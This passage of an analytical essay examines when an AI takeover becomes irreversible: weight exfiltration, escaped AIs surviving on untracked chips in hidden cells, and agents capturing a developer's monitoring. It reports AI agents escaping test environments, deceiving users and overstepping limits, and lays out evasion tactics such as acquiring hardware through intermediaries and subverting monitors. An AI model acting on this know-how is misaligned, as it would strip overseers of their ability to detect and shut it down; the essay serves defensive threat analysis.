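He treats covert exfiltration and public release together. If only a small group received the weights, authorities might be able to stop the weights from spreading further, but it would be extremely hard to verify that nobody had made another copy.

Much of his case depends on the difference between training a model and running it. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, and most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centers. But the finished model can run on only a few chips. A government might therefore be able to stop people from training a dangerous model but have no practical way to stop them from running one that already exists.

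Barnett and his coauthors made a related point a year earlier in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025). In their optimistic scenario, a rogue AI has reached only a few data centers, which authorities can easily locate and shut off. In the pessimistic one, many copies run on consumer hardware or on a network of hijacked machines. The paper warns that tracking down rogue AIs could be "very difficult or effectively impossible."

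In a 2026 paper, Barnett is especially pessimistic about stopping a catastrophically dangerous model that can also find its own compute, copy itself and adapt to shutdown attempts. Even shutting down the internet or setting off electromagnetic pulses to destroy electronics might not stop it, partly because some data centers have shielding.

The difference in hardware matters just as much in a takeover, since a copy needs the same few chips whether a person or an AI starts it. But Barnett rates even the training of a dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse, mainly because a government couldn't prove to its rivals that it had deleted every copy. That rating doesn't apply to a takeover, because a developer that catches its own model misbehaving doesn't have to convince a foreign power before switching it off. So the point of no return in a takeover comes no earlier than the escape.

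A government trying to keep a dangerous ability out of everyone's hands also fails more easily than a developer fighting a takeover. The government has failed if one criminal runs one copy of the model, even if the criminal fully controls it, but a takeover succeeds only if the AI survives and gains power while people are trying to stop it. Barnett's reasoning is therefore strong evidence that an escape would be hard to undo, but weaker evidence that it would determine whether the takeover succeeds.

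His warning that people may recognize a threshold only after crossing it applies here. A developer might notice a transfer the minute it ends and still not know whether it was the point of no return, because that depends on what the model can do. Barnett points out that nobody knows how to measure whether a system could bring about catastrophically dangerous AI development on its own.

### Weights without hardware

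One objection is that stolen weights do nothing without suitable hardware. Ladish agrees that most computers an AI might hack couldn't run it. But millions of suitable chips exist, so he thinks the problem is finding them, and he expects an AI to do that by targeting programmers who have access to such machines. It could slip malicious code into a software library that many of them use. Air and colleagues add that the hardware requirement could fall, because a model might train a smaller one to imitate it or hand its task to another model that needs less hardware.

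Jamieson O'Reilly, a security expert quoted by Futurism, argues that an AI sending 100 gigabytes through a company's network every time it hacks a new machine would almost certainly be caught. That is a good reason to expect an alarm during the first transfer, while there is still time to respond. Later transfers may attract less attention, because data centers that run AI routinely move large models.

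A shortage of hardware may also delay the danger from an escaped model, but it doesn't give the developer its control back. The copied weights can be stored while chips get cheaper and software gets more efficient, so a model that nobody could run unnoticed today might run on an ordinary office computer in a few years.

### How capable the escaped model has to be

By then, however, the model would be out of date, a problem Leike raised himself. He thought an escaped model most likely couldn't keep up with AI companies, which have far more chips, and would gradually lose influence. It might find a way to pay its own computing bills, perhaps through crime. He expected this to cause a lot of chaos and harm, but not necessarily a catastrophe.

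Published models are even better evidence that copying isn't enough. Leike notes that releasing a model's weights has the same effect as exfiltrating them, and many companies have released theirs. If copying alone were decisive, the first of those releases would have been the point of no return.

Gruetzemacher's classification of rogue AIs treats capability and spread separately. He calls a system entrenched if it is deeply embedded in infrastructure or has copies in many places.

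| | Not yet entrenched | Entrenched |
|---|---|---|
| **Less capable** | A nuisance that resists shutdown but is not hard to contain | A swarm of simple agents that is hard to eradicate |
| **Highly capable** | A newly escaped system that is still vulnerable for a short time | A power-seeking AI that anticipates attempts to contain it |

A swarm of simple agents could be impossible to remove completely, like many computer viruses, and still never threaten to take over. Barnett also expects that some self-copying systems might spread widely without being able to do large-scale harm.

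Some people who hold this view reply that a weak system would not stay weak. If copies differ, those that hide and spread best will leave the most descendants, so selection would over time favor AIs that are capable and hard to shut down. I find this unconvincing as a general argument.

Exact copies of a file don't vary, so selection can't favor some over others until the AI retrains itself or alters its own instructions. The AI would also have to improve faster than the companies' models, some of which defenders would be using to hunt for it.

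A weak escaped copy could be more dangerous if it helped a newer model escape than if it acted alone. Ladish worries about an escaped model communicating with a newer one still inside an AI company. He thinks models can already make this kind of contact, because in 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos broke out of a test environment and emailed a researcher.

Ladish nevertheless thinks a takeover would require much more than the ability to copy and hack. As long as people are better than AI at strategy and coordination, he thinks they can probably use their own agents to keep control of their infrastructure, even if AI worms infect less secure machines. He expects that to change when models surpass people at those skills.

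The view is therefore correct only if two claims are true. The first is that nobody can recall or reliably delete the copies, and the evidence for this is strong. The second is that the escaped model can find hardware, evade a determined search and gain power faster than its opponents can respond. Whether it can do so depends on the model, and no one has shown that the models of 2026 can.

Better security makes the second claim more likely to hold if a model does escape. Leike points out that if developers make escape harder, the models that still manage it will be more capable and will cause more harm. He concludes that developers should have to show that any model able to escape is aligned well enough not to seriously try.

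Even a highly capable model may not be safe from shutdown as soon as its weights have been copied out. Gruetzemacher calls the period just after an escape the "self-exfiltration window," when the system still depends on compute and networks that defenders can identify and has not yet set up backups. An alarm during this window could still come in time if the developer, the cloud provider and the authorities can act before the system has a second place to run.

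## The view that an escaped system can still be beaten

An AI that has copied its weights out still needs chips to run on, money to pay for them and a way to avoid the people looking for it. Some researchers therefore see an escape as the start of a contest, which the defender usually enters with more compute, more money and the law on its side.

Several of them argued about this in 2024 in the comments under a post by Charbel-Raphaël Segerie of CeSIA, an AI safety center in Paris. Segerie put the point of no return at autonomous replication, when AI systems could copy themselves between machines, pay for their own computing and adapt to attempts to shut them down.

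### What an escaped system is up against

Richard Ngo, who worked at OpenAI at the time, called this "not a very compelling threat model" in a forum exchange (*All of Richard_Ngo's Comments + Replies*). He expected escaped AIs to live at the fringes of society, constantly fighting off attempts to find them. To stay relevant, they would have to improve themselves as fast as the leading AI companies were improving their models, with far fewer chips. Leike had made much the same point a year earlier.

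Ngo didn't think the AIs could solve this problem by growing. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had pointed out that they would command vast amounts of fairly skilled labor, which no human organization outside the law has ever had. Ngo replied that having more labor would make them easier to detect and shut down. A group of AIs using millions of dollars' worth of compute would in effect be a large criminal organization, which the authorities have many ways to find and suppress.

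He also thought defenders could stop the AIs from paying for compute relatively easily, though police might struggle to stop the crimes that brought in the money. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper, proposes a scheme that would help. AI agents would hold assets and do business through legal entities called A-corps, and compute sellers could choose to deal with those instead of with a "clandestine unbanked agent." But no such scheme exists yet, and it would do little to stop sales by companies or people who don't care who their customers are.

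Another commenter argued that ordinary businesses would crowd out the escaped AIs. Companies would run similar agents legally, lowering the price of the work and raising the price of compute until an independent AI could no longer cover its costs. That seems plausible for an AI that sells honest services, but not for one that relies on fraud or stolen compute.

Ngo limited his argument to models of roughly human ability or slightly above. He thought a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people at nearly everything, could overcome all these obstacles. The argument therefore gets weaker as models improve.

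### Chips that nobody tracks

Hjalmar Wijk, in *All of Hjalmar_Wijk's Comments + Replies*, gave the most detailed answer. Wijk worked at METR, an organization that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and thought that shutting down every rogue AI might be "quite tough." An AI with money would have to get chips, set them up and avoid whoever was hunting it, and Wijk saw a way for it to do each.

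Many gaming and data center chips around the world were untracked, and Wijk knew of plenty of places that would rent or sell them with minimal identity checks. Someone else in the thread had rented three eight-chip servers the week before without any identity check. An AI could pay people to buy chips in shops, take deliveries through intermediaries or set up fake startups to place the orders. Even if the United States and its allies bought up or confiscated gaming cards, other countries might not follow. The AI could rent space for the chips from data center operators who ask few questions, or put small clusters in ordinary office buildings.

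To survive the police, the AI could split into dozens or hundreds of separate cells with different security arrangements, so that a mistake in one would not expose the rest. Wijk noted that governments have found insurgent groups and hacker networks very hard to eliminate completely, even with enormous resources. He thought none of this required superhuman ability.

According to Longterm Wiki, METR found no decisive barrier to rogue agents growing to the equivalent of thousands or even millions of human workers. The agents could raise money through scams such as impersonating a company's executives or suppliers by email, and hidden clusters would make shutting them down impractical.

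However, Wijk didn't claim that rogue AIs could get even 5% of the world's chips, or as many as a well-funded legitimate company could. He thought the world could shut them out of most of the supply, and that their position would worsen as manufacturers took increasing care with newer chips. He also agreed that a takeover would probably require much greater abilities or many more resources than survival does, and he wasn't arguing that people should focus on the risk of fairly dumb agents causing a disaster by copying themselves.

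Ngo mostly doubts that an escaped system could win, while Wijk doubts that anyone could eliminate it. Both could be right, because a few cells of the system might survive for years without becoming a serious threat, as some criminal groups do. If defenders can keep such a system small and prevent it from doing much, they have contained it, and it has not passed the point of no return.

Segerie doubted that governments would try to stop an escaped AI. Most AI development is useful, and rules against rogue agents would also hinder everyone else, so he expected governments to act only after a big warning. Even then, an AI that hid on laptops and had some human helpers might persist like an endemic virus. He accepted that a weak one might remain just an annoyance, but said that nobody knew how fast it would evolve or whether it would stop evolving.

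Another commenter, Donald Hobson, questioned Ngo's assumption that the companies would have more compute. He argued that an AI good at hacking could steal computers, perhaps taking over more than 90% of the internet. But most of those machines couldn't run a large model, so the AI would control a much smaller share of the world's AI compute. Someone else asked why such an AI would need to improve itself when it could steal the companies' latest models. This is a better objection, because the AI would no longer have to keep up with the companies by itself. Stealing the models would, however, mean going back to the best-guarded computers it could attack, which would give the companies another chance to catch it.

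### How much hardware one copy needs

A cell needs at least enough hardware to run one copy of the model. In 2024, Greenblatt thought a large model's weights might take 5 terabytes even after compression, too much for any single server of the time. But he suggested that several servers could share the work over an ordinary data center connection, and Wijk checked the arithmetic.

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It represents each token as a list of numbers, and each layer in a long series turns that list into a new one. If every server holds some of the layers, the weights never have to move, and each server only sends the next one its latest list for each token.

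Wijk's estimate goes as follows:

1. The model has 10 trillion parameters (the individual numbers in its weights). At one byte each, they take up 10 terabytes.
2. The AI has twenty servers, each with eight Nvidia H100 chips. At 80 gigabytes per chip, they have 12.8 terabytes of fast memory, which is enough for the weights and some working data.
3. The list that passes between servers has 32,768 numbers. At one byte each, that is about 32 kilobytes per token.
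4. A link that carries 1 gigabyte a second can carry about 30,000 of these lists a second. The model therefore can't process more than about 30,000 tokens a second, and Wijk halved this to 15,000 to allow for imperfect use of the link.
5. Only a quarter of the parameters work on any one token. At two operations per parameter, a token takes 5 trillion operations, or 250 billion per server. At 15,000 tokens a second, each server performs 3.75 quadrillion operations a second, about 20–25% of what its chips can do.

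The link is the bottleneck because every token has to cross it, and adding more servers to the chain wouldn't raise the limit. More than three quarters of the chips' capacity goes unused while they wait for data. Wijk called the arrangement borderline but thought it would probably work.

The limit applies to all the agents on the cluster combined. Fifteen thousand tokens a second is roughly as much text as 4,500 people produce talking at once. Any single agent would be slow, because each token has to pass through all twenty servers before the model can start on the next one.

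A slower link lowers the limit in proportion, so at 100 megabytes a second it would be about 3,000 tokens a second. Slowing the links might therefore be a defense. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* proposes limiting the connections between groups of chips, because training a model requires far more communication than running a finished one. According to the paper, governments with a year's notice could securely limit connections to 100 kilobits a second. If such a limit applied between Wijk's servers, they could pass only one token every 2.6 seconds. But it would not slow down a model that fits on one server, and an escaped AI would look for hardware without the limit.

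### What has changed since 2024

Chips now have much more memory. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes, so five eight-chip servers could hold the model that needed twenty in Wijk's estimate. A single rack of 72 GB200 chips has more than 13 terabytes and much faster internal links, which removes the bottleneck. But the rack draws about 120 kilowatts and needs liquid cooling, so an AI could not easily hide one in an ordinary office.

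Some capable models are also much smaller than the one Wijk imagined. Barnett puts the top open-weight models at one terabyte, a tenth of Wijk's figure. *8x DGX Spark Cluster Build Report*, a post on Nvidia's developer forum, describes a model with 550 billion parameters running on eight small desktop machines. Its weights, compressed to four bits per parameter, take up about 275 gigabytes. How fast the machines generated text depended on their memory and not on the connection between them, although that connection was about twelve times as fast as the one in Wijk's estimate.

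Companies rarely publish the sizes of their best models, so outsiders don't know how many servers a stolen one would need. Air and colleagues think the most capable models may still require specialized infrastructure, but Barnett thinks it very likely that a catastrophically dangerous model could run on an unmonitored cluster.

Cell size strongly affects how well a network of cells survives. Suppose each server has a 1% chance of attracting attention in any month, and that finding one server exposes its whole cell but no other cells.

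| Servers per cell | Chance of losing a cell each month | How often each surviving cell must set up another to keep the number steady |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18% | Every 4.5 months |
| 5 | 5% | Every 19 months |
| 1 | 1% | Every 99 months |

If all thousand servers formed one connected network, the defender would almost certainly find it within a month, which supports Ngo's claim that growth makes a system easier to detect. But if the servers were split into separate cells, the defender could make many detections and still fall behind, because each one would remove only a small part of the system. A single detection would no longer be enough, unless the captured cell revealed how to find the others.

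Moving to smaller cells helps an escaped AI survive more than it helps the AI compete. A thousand separate servers have no more computing power than a thousand connected ones, and they are harder to use together, for instance to train a better model.

### When the defender wants to slow down

Greenblatt agreed that rogue AIs would probably struggle to keep up with the companies. He was more worried that if people wanted the companies to slow down, the companies might stop improving their models while an escaped AI kept improving itself. He guessed that quite powerful rogue AIs could make a serious attempt at a slowdown 20% less likely to work. Taken literally, that would reduce a 50% chance of success to 40%.

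Ngo answered that a world able to pause AI development could also "easily throttle" escaped AIs. Greenblatt thought this was likely, at perhaps 60%, but not likely enough to feel comfortable. He thought that cutting off rogue agents completely might be considerably harder than a big slowdown, and that a full defense might require measures organizations would refuse to take, such as releasing huge numbers of controlled AI agents, some of which might commit crimes, to use up the opportunities that rogue ones would otherwise exploit. Another reply pointed out that AI companies have human employees, which makes their projects easier to track and stop.

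Greenblatt's worry seems justified, because an escape is the kind of event that would persuade people to slow down. But during a pause on training new models, defenders could still use the models and chips they already have to hunt for the escaped system. That system would start well behind and would have to catch up with a small fraction of their compute. It probably couldn't do so in a few months, but it might over many years, so a long pause would have to come with a continuing effort to find the system and deny it chips.

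### A response that grows with the threat

Gruetzemacher developed this view into a plan for responding to escapes of different severity. His framework covers cases in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is either "extremely costly" or "impossible." He treats the extremely costly cases as ones that need a plan for fighting back. The impossible cases are past the point of no return, so people can only try to prevent them.

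The plan targets what an AI needs to operate, so defenders don't have to find every copy before they act. Gruetzemacher names five kinds of infrastructure: data centers, networks, autonomous robots, production and electric power. An AI would need all five to function on a global scale, though it might survive locally with only some of them. He lists them roughly in order of how much shutting them down would harm people.

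He then divides containment into three classes, with more senior people authorizing each step up.

| Class | When to use it | Measures against a hostile AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The incident doesn't justify significant limits on critical infrastructure | Closer monitoring, isolating particular systems, using other AIs against it; at most, disrupting one data center |
| 1 | It justifies significant limits | Shutting down computing clusters or cloud regions, cutting network connections, disabling robots |
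| 2 | It justifies an emergency shutdown | Shutting down power and production, despite catastrophic harm to the public |

Accidents need different treatment. If many AI systems interact too fast for people to follow, for example, Gruetzemacher recommends automatic circuit breakers like those that halt stock trading during a crash. They act at once and are easy to reset. But a hostile AI adapts to what defenders do, so each measure against it should stay in place until defenders have verified that the threat is gone. He compares this approach to the escalation ladders of nuclear strategy.

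Gruetzemacher accepts that a contained AI may survive for a while, but says that recovery can begin once the AI is contained, although removing it completely would make recovery much easier.

Class 1 works only if the AI depends on infrastructure that the authorities can control, and Gruetzemacher warns that a sophisticated AI might have spread to consumer devices. He also expects few cases between an AI confined to a single data center and one that has spread widely, so the defender may have to go from a local response to a very large one in a single step.

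Gruetzemacher's rule for choosing a class is that the incident should do at least as much damage as the response. If people count only the damage they can already see, an AI could avoid triggering Class 1 by doing little harm while it gathers resources. They would also have to count the harm they expect later, which is much easier to dispute. Class 2 requires extremely confident verification and approval at the highest political level, and he admits that such confidence may not come quickly. The response therefore takes longer when the threat is more severe and less time is left.

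His framework also leaves out detection and verification, so it can't show how often an alarm would come early enough for any of these measures. He doesn't work out how countries would cooperate either, although a widely spread AI would almost certainly cross borders.

### Moving cases from impossible to costly

Gruetzemacher's most useful idea is that defenders can move the point of no return. He argues that if they build systems around physical and mathematical limits that no amount of intelligence can overcome, they don't have to outsmart a superintelligent AI.

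One of his examples is a robot that stops working unless it regularly receives a cryptographic permission from equipment under human control. The robot's hardware would enforce this, so new software could not override it. Another is a power station that people can shut down by hand and that takes two people on site to restart. An AI that could not seize the robots or the power supply by hacking would have to rely on less certain methods, such as persuading people to help, and would be more likely to fail or give itself away.

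He would also regulate equipment that could help an AI overpower humanity, such as the machines used to engineer pathogens. This would protect against human terrorists too.

The other kind of preparation makes containment less harmful. A government with backup power and stores of food and medicine can shut down networks with fewer deaths, so its leaders are more likely to order the shutdown in time. A threat to cut the power may not deter an AI that knows the country could not survive without electricity. Gruetzemacher hopes that credible preparations would deter some AIs from trying to take over. He acknowledges that deterrence may fail with a system that expects its developer to replace it soon, because it might prefer a risky attempt to none.

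Nobody has shown that these protections would hold against a superintelligent AI. Gruetzemacher assumes in his examples that systems secure today would remain so, which may be the hardest part to guarantee. He calls this work politically easier than slowing AI development, but says it would need significant resources and that it is unclear who could manage it. Still, the case for moving the boundary doesn't depend on perfect protection, because if it took two more days before an AI could control the power supply, some alarms that would have come too late would come in time.

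### Decisive strategic advantage

The latest possible point of no return comes when an AI gains a decisive strategic advantage. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who introduced the idea, defined it in the 2014 book *Superintelligence* as a level of technological and other advantages that would let an AI achieve complete world domination. Once an AI has this advantage, everyone else combined can no longer stop it, so detecting it later can't restore control. Gruetzemacher uses the same threshold to separate cases where regaining control is impossible from those where it would involve extreme losses.

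EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* stresses that the threshold for a decisive advantage depends on the situation. A technology that would have let its owner rule the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. The same AI could therefore have a decisive advantage over a world that left its robots and power stations open to attack, but not over one that secured them.

In Bostrom's takeover scenario, a defender might still detect the AI after it has escaped but before it can win. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group summary of Bostrom's book, divides the scenario into phases. Researchers first build an AI that becomes increasingly good at improving itself, until it does most of that work and gains extraordinary abilities. The AI then prepares in secret, pretending to be friendly and escaping if it needs to. Any escape would happen during this secret phase, before the AI carries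 out its plan openly.

If the point of no return comes when the AI gains a decisive advantage, a cloud provider might still detect it in time by noticing that a customer with a false identity is renting hundreds of chips. So might a bank that traces the proceeds of a fraud to those rentals. Later signs might include tampering with robot controls, attempts to disable the manual shutdown at power stations, and suspicious orders for laboratory equipment. Everyone will notice once the AI acts openly, but by then it will be too late, as with the destroyed pump.

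A point of no return this late can improve the defender's chances considerably, even if detection outside the company is poor. Suppose again that there are six steps and that only the first two happen before the escape, with a 30% chance of detection at each. If the escape is the point of no return, the defender stops the attempt 51% of the time. If the defender can also stop it during the four later steps, with only a 10% chance of detection at each, this rises to 68%. If half of the responses to those later detections fail, it is 60%.

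Placing the point of no return at a decisive advantage is too optimistic for many defenders, though. Such an advantage guarantees that they can no longer correct the AI, but they could lose that ability much earlier. A government that can't identify the right data centers, or won't accept the consequences of closing them, may be unable to stop the AI even while it is still far from dominating the world. An AI might also conceal its advantage for months before using it, so the defenders would not know that it was too late to correct it.

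World domination is also very hard to achieve. It may be much harder than destroying the world or threatening to, according to a post on the EA Forum, because an AI that dominates may have to be safe from every present and future attack. An escaped AI that could still be beaten might therefore kill a great many people first.

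## The view that the decisive step is capturing the AI company's own systems

An AI that stays inside its developer's data centers doesn't have to find or pay for chips, or hide from the police. The company buys and maintains the hardware and gives its AI agents access to the code they work on. Some researchers therefore worry most about an AI that stays there and takes over the systems its developer would use to notice and stop it.

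### Catastrophes with and without a rogue deployment

In 2024, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research sorted possible AI catastrophes by whether they involve a "rogue deployment". He imagined a developer that applies safety measures whenever it uses a powerful model, such as having a weaker but more trustworthy model review everything the powerful one does. A rogue deployment occurs when the powerful model runs anywhere without those measures.

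An AI catastrophe may involve a rogue deployment, in which the model gets a copy of itself running without the safety measures and that copy causes the disaster. Starting the copy harms nobody, but the disaster is much harder to prevent afterwards. A catastrophe can also happen without a rogue deployment, if the safety measures operate the whole time but turn out to be inadequate. For example, a model that writes intelligence analyses might slip in carefully chosen errors until a government starts a foolish war.

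Shlegeris worries about rogue deployments mainly because they take so little effort to start. Unless an AI is wildly superhuman, it must take many suspicious actions to gain power over the world, and each one is a chance for safety measures to detect it. Starting a rogue deployment may take only a short program if the model already works on a computer that holds its own weights. The rogue copy can then take the suspicious actions unmonitored, so the developer loses most of its chances to notice before those actions begin.

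Even a tiny deployment, such as ten chips running for an hour, might let the AI take thousands of unmonitored actions in search of a way to set up something more lasting.

| Type of catastrophe | Where the AI runs | What makes it hard or easy to prevent | How to stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rogue deployment | On approved systems with safety measures | The AI has to take many actions under observation | Switch off the approved model |
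| Internal rogue deployment | On the developer's compute, without safety measures | A short program may be enough to start it | Shut down the data center |
| External rogue deployment | On hardware the developer doesn't control | The weights have to leave, and limits on uploads can block them | Find and cut off every copy |

Shlegeris expected simple measures to work fairly well against the theft of weights, so he suspected that internal deployments might be the bigger problem. He later said this problem was probably more important than self-exfiltration for a company that uses possibly untrustworthy agents in its own work. He worries much more about agents that do research with direct access to the weights than about agents that can only send requests through a restricted interface.

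But he also pointed out that a developer can end an internal deployment more reliably than an external one because it knows where its data center is, though doing so would be expensive. An internal deployment can therefore be a point of no return only if something keeps people from using the off switch they still have.

### Cotra's path from a hidden deployment to a takeover

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, suggested in August 2026 what that something might be. She had just spent several days at OpenAI helping to write METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which examined the attack on Hugging Face. In a passage that Platformer quotes, Cotra wrote that the incident felt like "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover," by a route that starts with the AI company itself. Her path runs as follows:

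1. Agents set up a covert deployment inside the company and work hard to keep it going.
2. They compromise the security and monitoring systems that might find or remove it.
3. The company notices nothing and keeps buying compute and training more capable models. The agents draw these models into their group and try to make sure that they serve its interests.
4. The newer models hide, protect and enlarge the deployment better than the older ones could.
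5. The company hands more of its work to its agents, including the development of new AI, until the group in effect runs the company and shapes every later system.
6. Governments and armed forces may by then depend on those systems, which could let the group seize hard power.

The agents that start this process only have to stay hidden until better models arrive that can finish it. Ngo expected escaped AIs to fall behind as the companies made progress. On Cotra's path, that progress helps the AIs, because the company is training the group's next members.

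AI companies have already handed some of their development work to AI. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* reports that Claude writes over 80% of Anthropic's code, and that OpenAI has raised the proportion of its computing power devoted to writing internal AI code a hundredfold in six months. But The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes an 11-week METR study, published in November 2026, which found that human researchers at Anthropic were still in control and used AI largely as a research assistant. Those with access to the best internal model estimated that it made them about twelve times as productive. METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more.

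A hidden group of agents inside an AI company could complete the last step simply by waiting while ordinary economic and political pressures made the company indispensable. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could permanently lose control of their societies without any AI coordinating against them. Governments and economies serve people partly because they need people's labor and cooperation. As AI replaces that labor, these institutions have less reason to serve people, and the companies that profit can use their wealth to influence politics and public opinion.

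Recruiting the newer models looks like the step most likely to fail. AI companies can't yet reliably make a model pursue the goals they intend, and the agents would have to do it in secret, perhaps by tampering with training data. A single new model might expose the plan by reporting them. But successive models from one company have similar training and may have similar tendencies from the start. The agents in the July attack cooperated readily even though OpenAI had meant to keep them apart.

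### Why the later detections disappear together

Capturing the monitoring stops an alarm from being raised, while copying the weights out only limits how the developer can respond to one. A company might have one system that reads agents' reasoning, another that checks network traffic and a third that looks for unexplained computing jobs. If agents control the place where all three store their records, or the AI models that interpret those records, the company can no longer rely on any of the three to detect later steps.

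Rein (2026) argues in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* that monitoring an adversarial agent helps only if the agent can't subvert the monitoring. A developer should therefore treat everything an agent writes, including its reasoning, as untrusted, and protect the systems that record and display this output as carefully as the developer's most sensitive infrastructure. Rein also notes that current AIs are still relatively bad at concealment and that the incidents of 2026 left a lot of evidence.

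Once capture is possible, the developer also learns less from an absence of alerts. Suppose it thinks there is a 10% chance that a rogue deployment exists, and that its monitoring would have a 70% chance of detecting one in any given month. After one month without an alert, the chance that a rogue deployment exists drops to about 3%, and further months without one bring it close to zero. If half of all such deployments would have disabled the monitoring first, one month without an alert lowers the chance only to about 7%, and no number of such months can bring it below 5%, because disabled monitoring never raises an alert. To get below that figure, the developer has to check by some other means that the monitoring still works.

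Detectors can also lose their independence without anyone attacking them. The outside investigators of the July attack had too much material to read, so they analyzed it with AI models similar to those that had carried out the attack. In The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, Wijk calls the AI analysis "very credulous" and says that the rogue agents' own reasoning often swayed it. The investigators noticed no case of the analyzing model, GPT-5.6 Sol, lying to them, but according to Platformer they weren't confident that they would have noticed one.

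This dependence will probably grow. Christiano expects large parts of AI development to become extremely hard for people to follow, so that they will have to rely on AI to measure and review other AI (BetaKit, *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says*, 2026). The number of independent monitors at a developer could then fall each year even as the total number rises.

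### What METR found at four companies

The best evidence on whether agents could take the first step predates the July attack. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning, and shared non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. The assessment covered February 16 to March 16. METR wrote a private report for each company, agreed with it on what could become public, and published its overall findings in May.

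METR asked whether agents inside these companies had the means, motive and opportunity to start a rogue deployment. It defined a rogue deployment by whether people knew about the agents and had permitted them, whereas Shlegeris defined it by whether the safety measures were missing.

According to METR's *Progress Report*, agents could complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, as long as the results were easy to check. They were considerably worse at strategic judgment, stealth and predicting what an opponent would do, the skills a hidden deployment would need most.

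Agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish, or to look as if they had finished. METR documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. But outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken extreme actions to gain long-term power. An agent that cheats on a task might start a small deployment to get more compute for that task, and have no reason to keep the deployment running afterwards.

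To study opportunity, a METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic playing a misbehaving model. The researcher disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort, but the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the notes and brainstorming behind the attempt. Models at the time could not carry out long chains of reasoning without writing them down, so METR concluded that it would be very hard for them to disable or fool the monitors as the researcher had.

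METR's overall judgment depends on how "robust" a deployment is, meaning how much scrutiny and opposition it would survive.

| What the deployment would face | METR's judgment of the agents of February and March 2026 |
|---|---|
| The company's normal safeguards | They could plausibly start a small deployment |
| An active investigation by the company | They could not hide a deployment of significant scale |
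| A high-priority effort to shut it down | They could not make such a deployment survive |

A deployment has passed the point of no return only if it can survive a high-priority effort to shut it down. One that evades routine monitoring for a year might still be shut down within a day of being found. Agents running in a data center that the company can switch off must rely mostly on staying hidden, or on making the company unwilling to switch it off.

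METR disclosed limits of the assessment. Any company could have withdrawn without the public learning of it. Companies could also remove non-public details, and METR noted a removal only if it judged the details highly relevant to its conclusions. METR also left out some unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend or that mattered little to the result. It stood by its findings, and these compromises seem more likely to have hidden real weaknesses than to have produced false ones.

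### A forecast that runs to early 2027

In her post of late August 2026, Cotra also forecast that the best agents would be capable of establishing a covert and persistent rogue deployment inside an AI company within about six months, or by roughly the end of February 2027. The forecast covers only the first step of her path to takeover, and it concerns what agents will be able to do, whether or not they do it. Some readers misread it as a prediction of a takeover within six months.

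METR's spring report also supports this view. Futurism's *Top AI Models Showing Disturbing Behavior as They Become More Advanced* (2026) quotes the report's warning that deployments could become more robust in the near future unless companies improved alignment, security and monitoring. But Wiblin notes that Cotra led the METR research with Wijk, so the report's agreement with Cotra is weaker support than it looks.

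METR tentatively planned to repeat the assessment in late 2026, but the repeat had not appeared by late November. At that point, METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* listed only one later exercise, from August to October. Those dates fit the study of Anthropic, which measured how much AI was speeding up research. That study did not cover the other three companies or test for rogue deployments. In its accompanying *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its models as of July 15 were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

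An assessment in early 2027 could confirm the forecast by showing that agents can keep a deployment running through an active search with the company's real safeguards switched on. The discovery of a real deployment that had survived weeks of searching could also confirm it. A repeat of METR's assessment would count strongly against the forecast if it found that agents still couldn't hide from an investigation.

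If February passes without anyone detecting a lasting deployment, it could easily remain unclear whether Cotra was right. Agents might be capable of such a deployment and not attempt one, and a successful one would go undetected. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, concedes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to seize control, and that companies' safety claims are too imprecise to prove or disprove.

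### People still own the machines and the power supply

The obvious objection to Cotra's path is that the agents run on someone else's hardware. The company can stop paying for it, the data center's operator can disconnect it, and a government can have its electricity cut off, all without having to outwit the agents or search the world for copies.

A company that can't tell rogue jobs from approved ones would have to stop all of them. If the rogue deployment used a thousandth of the company's compute, the company would have to shut down the other 99.9% as well. Managers would want strong evidence before doing that, but the AI would have captured the systems that normally supply it.

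People might also help the agents. Gibbs quotes Christiano as saying in Toronto that an AI resisting a company or a government could recruit human allies or play people with conflicting goals against each other. Customers who relied on the models would have their own reasons to object to a shutdown. Captured security systems would also no longer keep the model weights inside the company, so agents that expected a shutdown could try to copy themselves out. If they succeeded, the internal deployment would become an external one.

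Christiano told Patel that people might have very little chance of controlling a sufficiently capable AI even if it had been trained entirely inside a data center, but he had superintelligence in mind. The objection is strong for agents closer to those of 2026, at least until the company and its customers can no longer do without them. Capturing the monitoring doesn't remove the power switch, so it isn't always a point of no return by itself. It becomes one if the people who control the switch don't learn that they need to use it until they are no longer willing or able to.

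### One honest source of evidence

A defender may not need many detectors if one of them stays out of the agents' reach. If an independent source has a 5% chance of exposing the deployment in any month, its chance of doing so within a year is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%, even when every other detector has failed. On Cotra's path, such a source has time to expose the deployment because the agents have to stay hidden while the company trains several new models.

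That may take less than a year, though. Anthropic finished training three successive internal models between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express. If agents needed only four months, the same source would have a 19% chance of exposing them.

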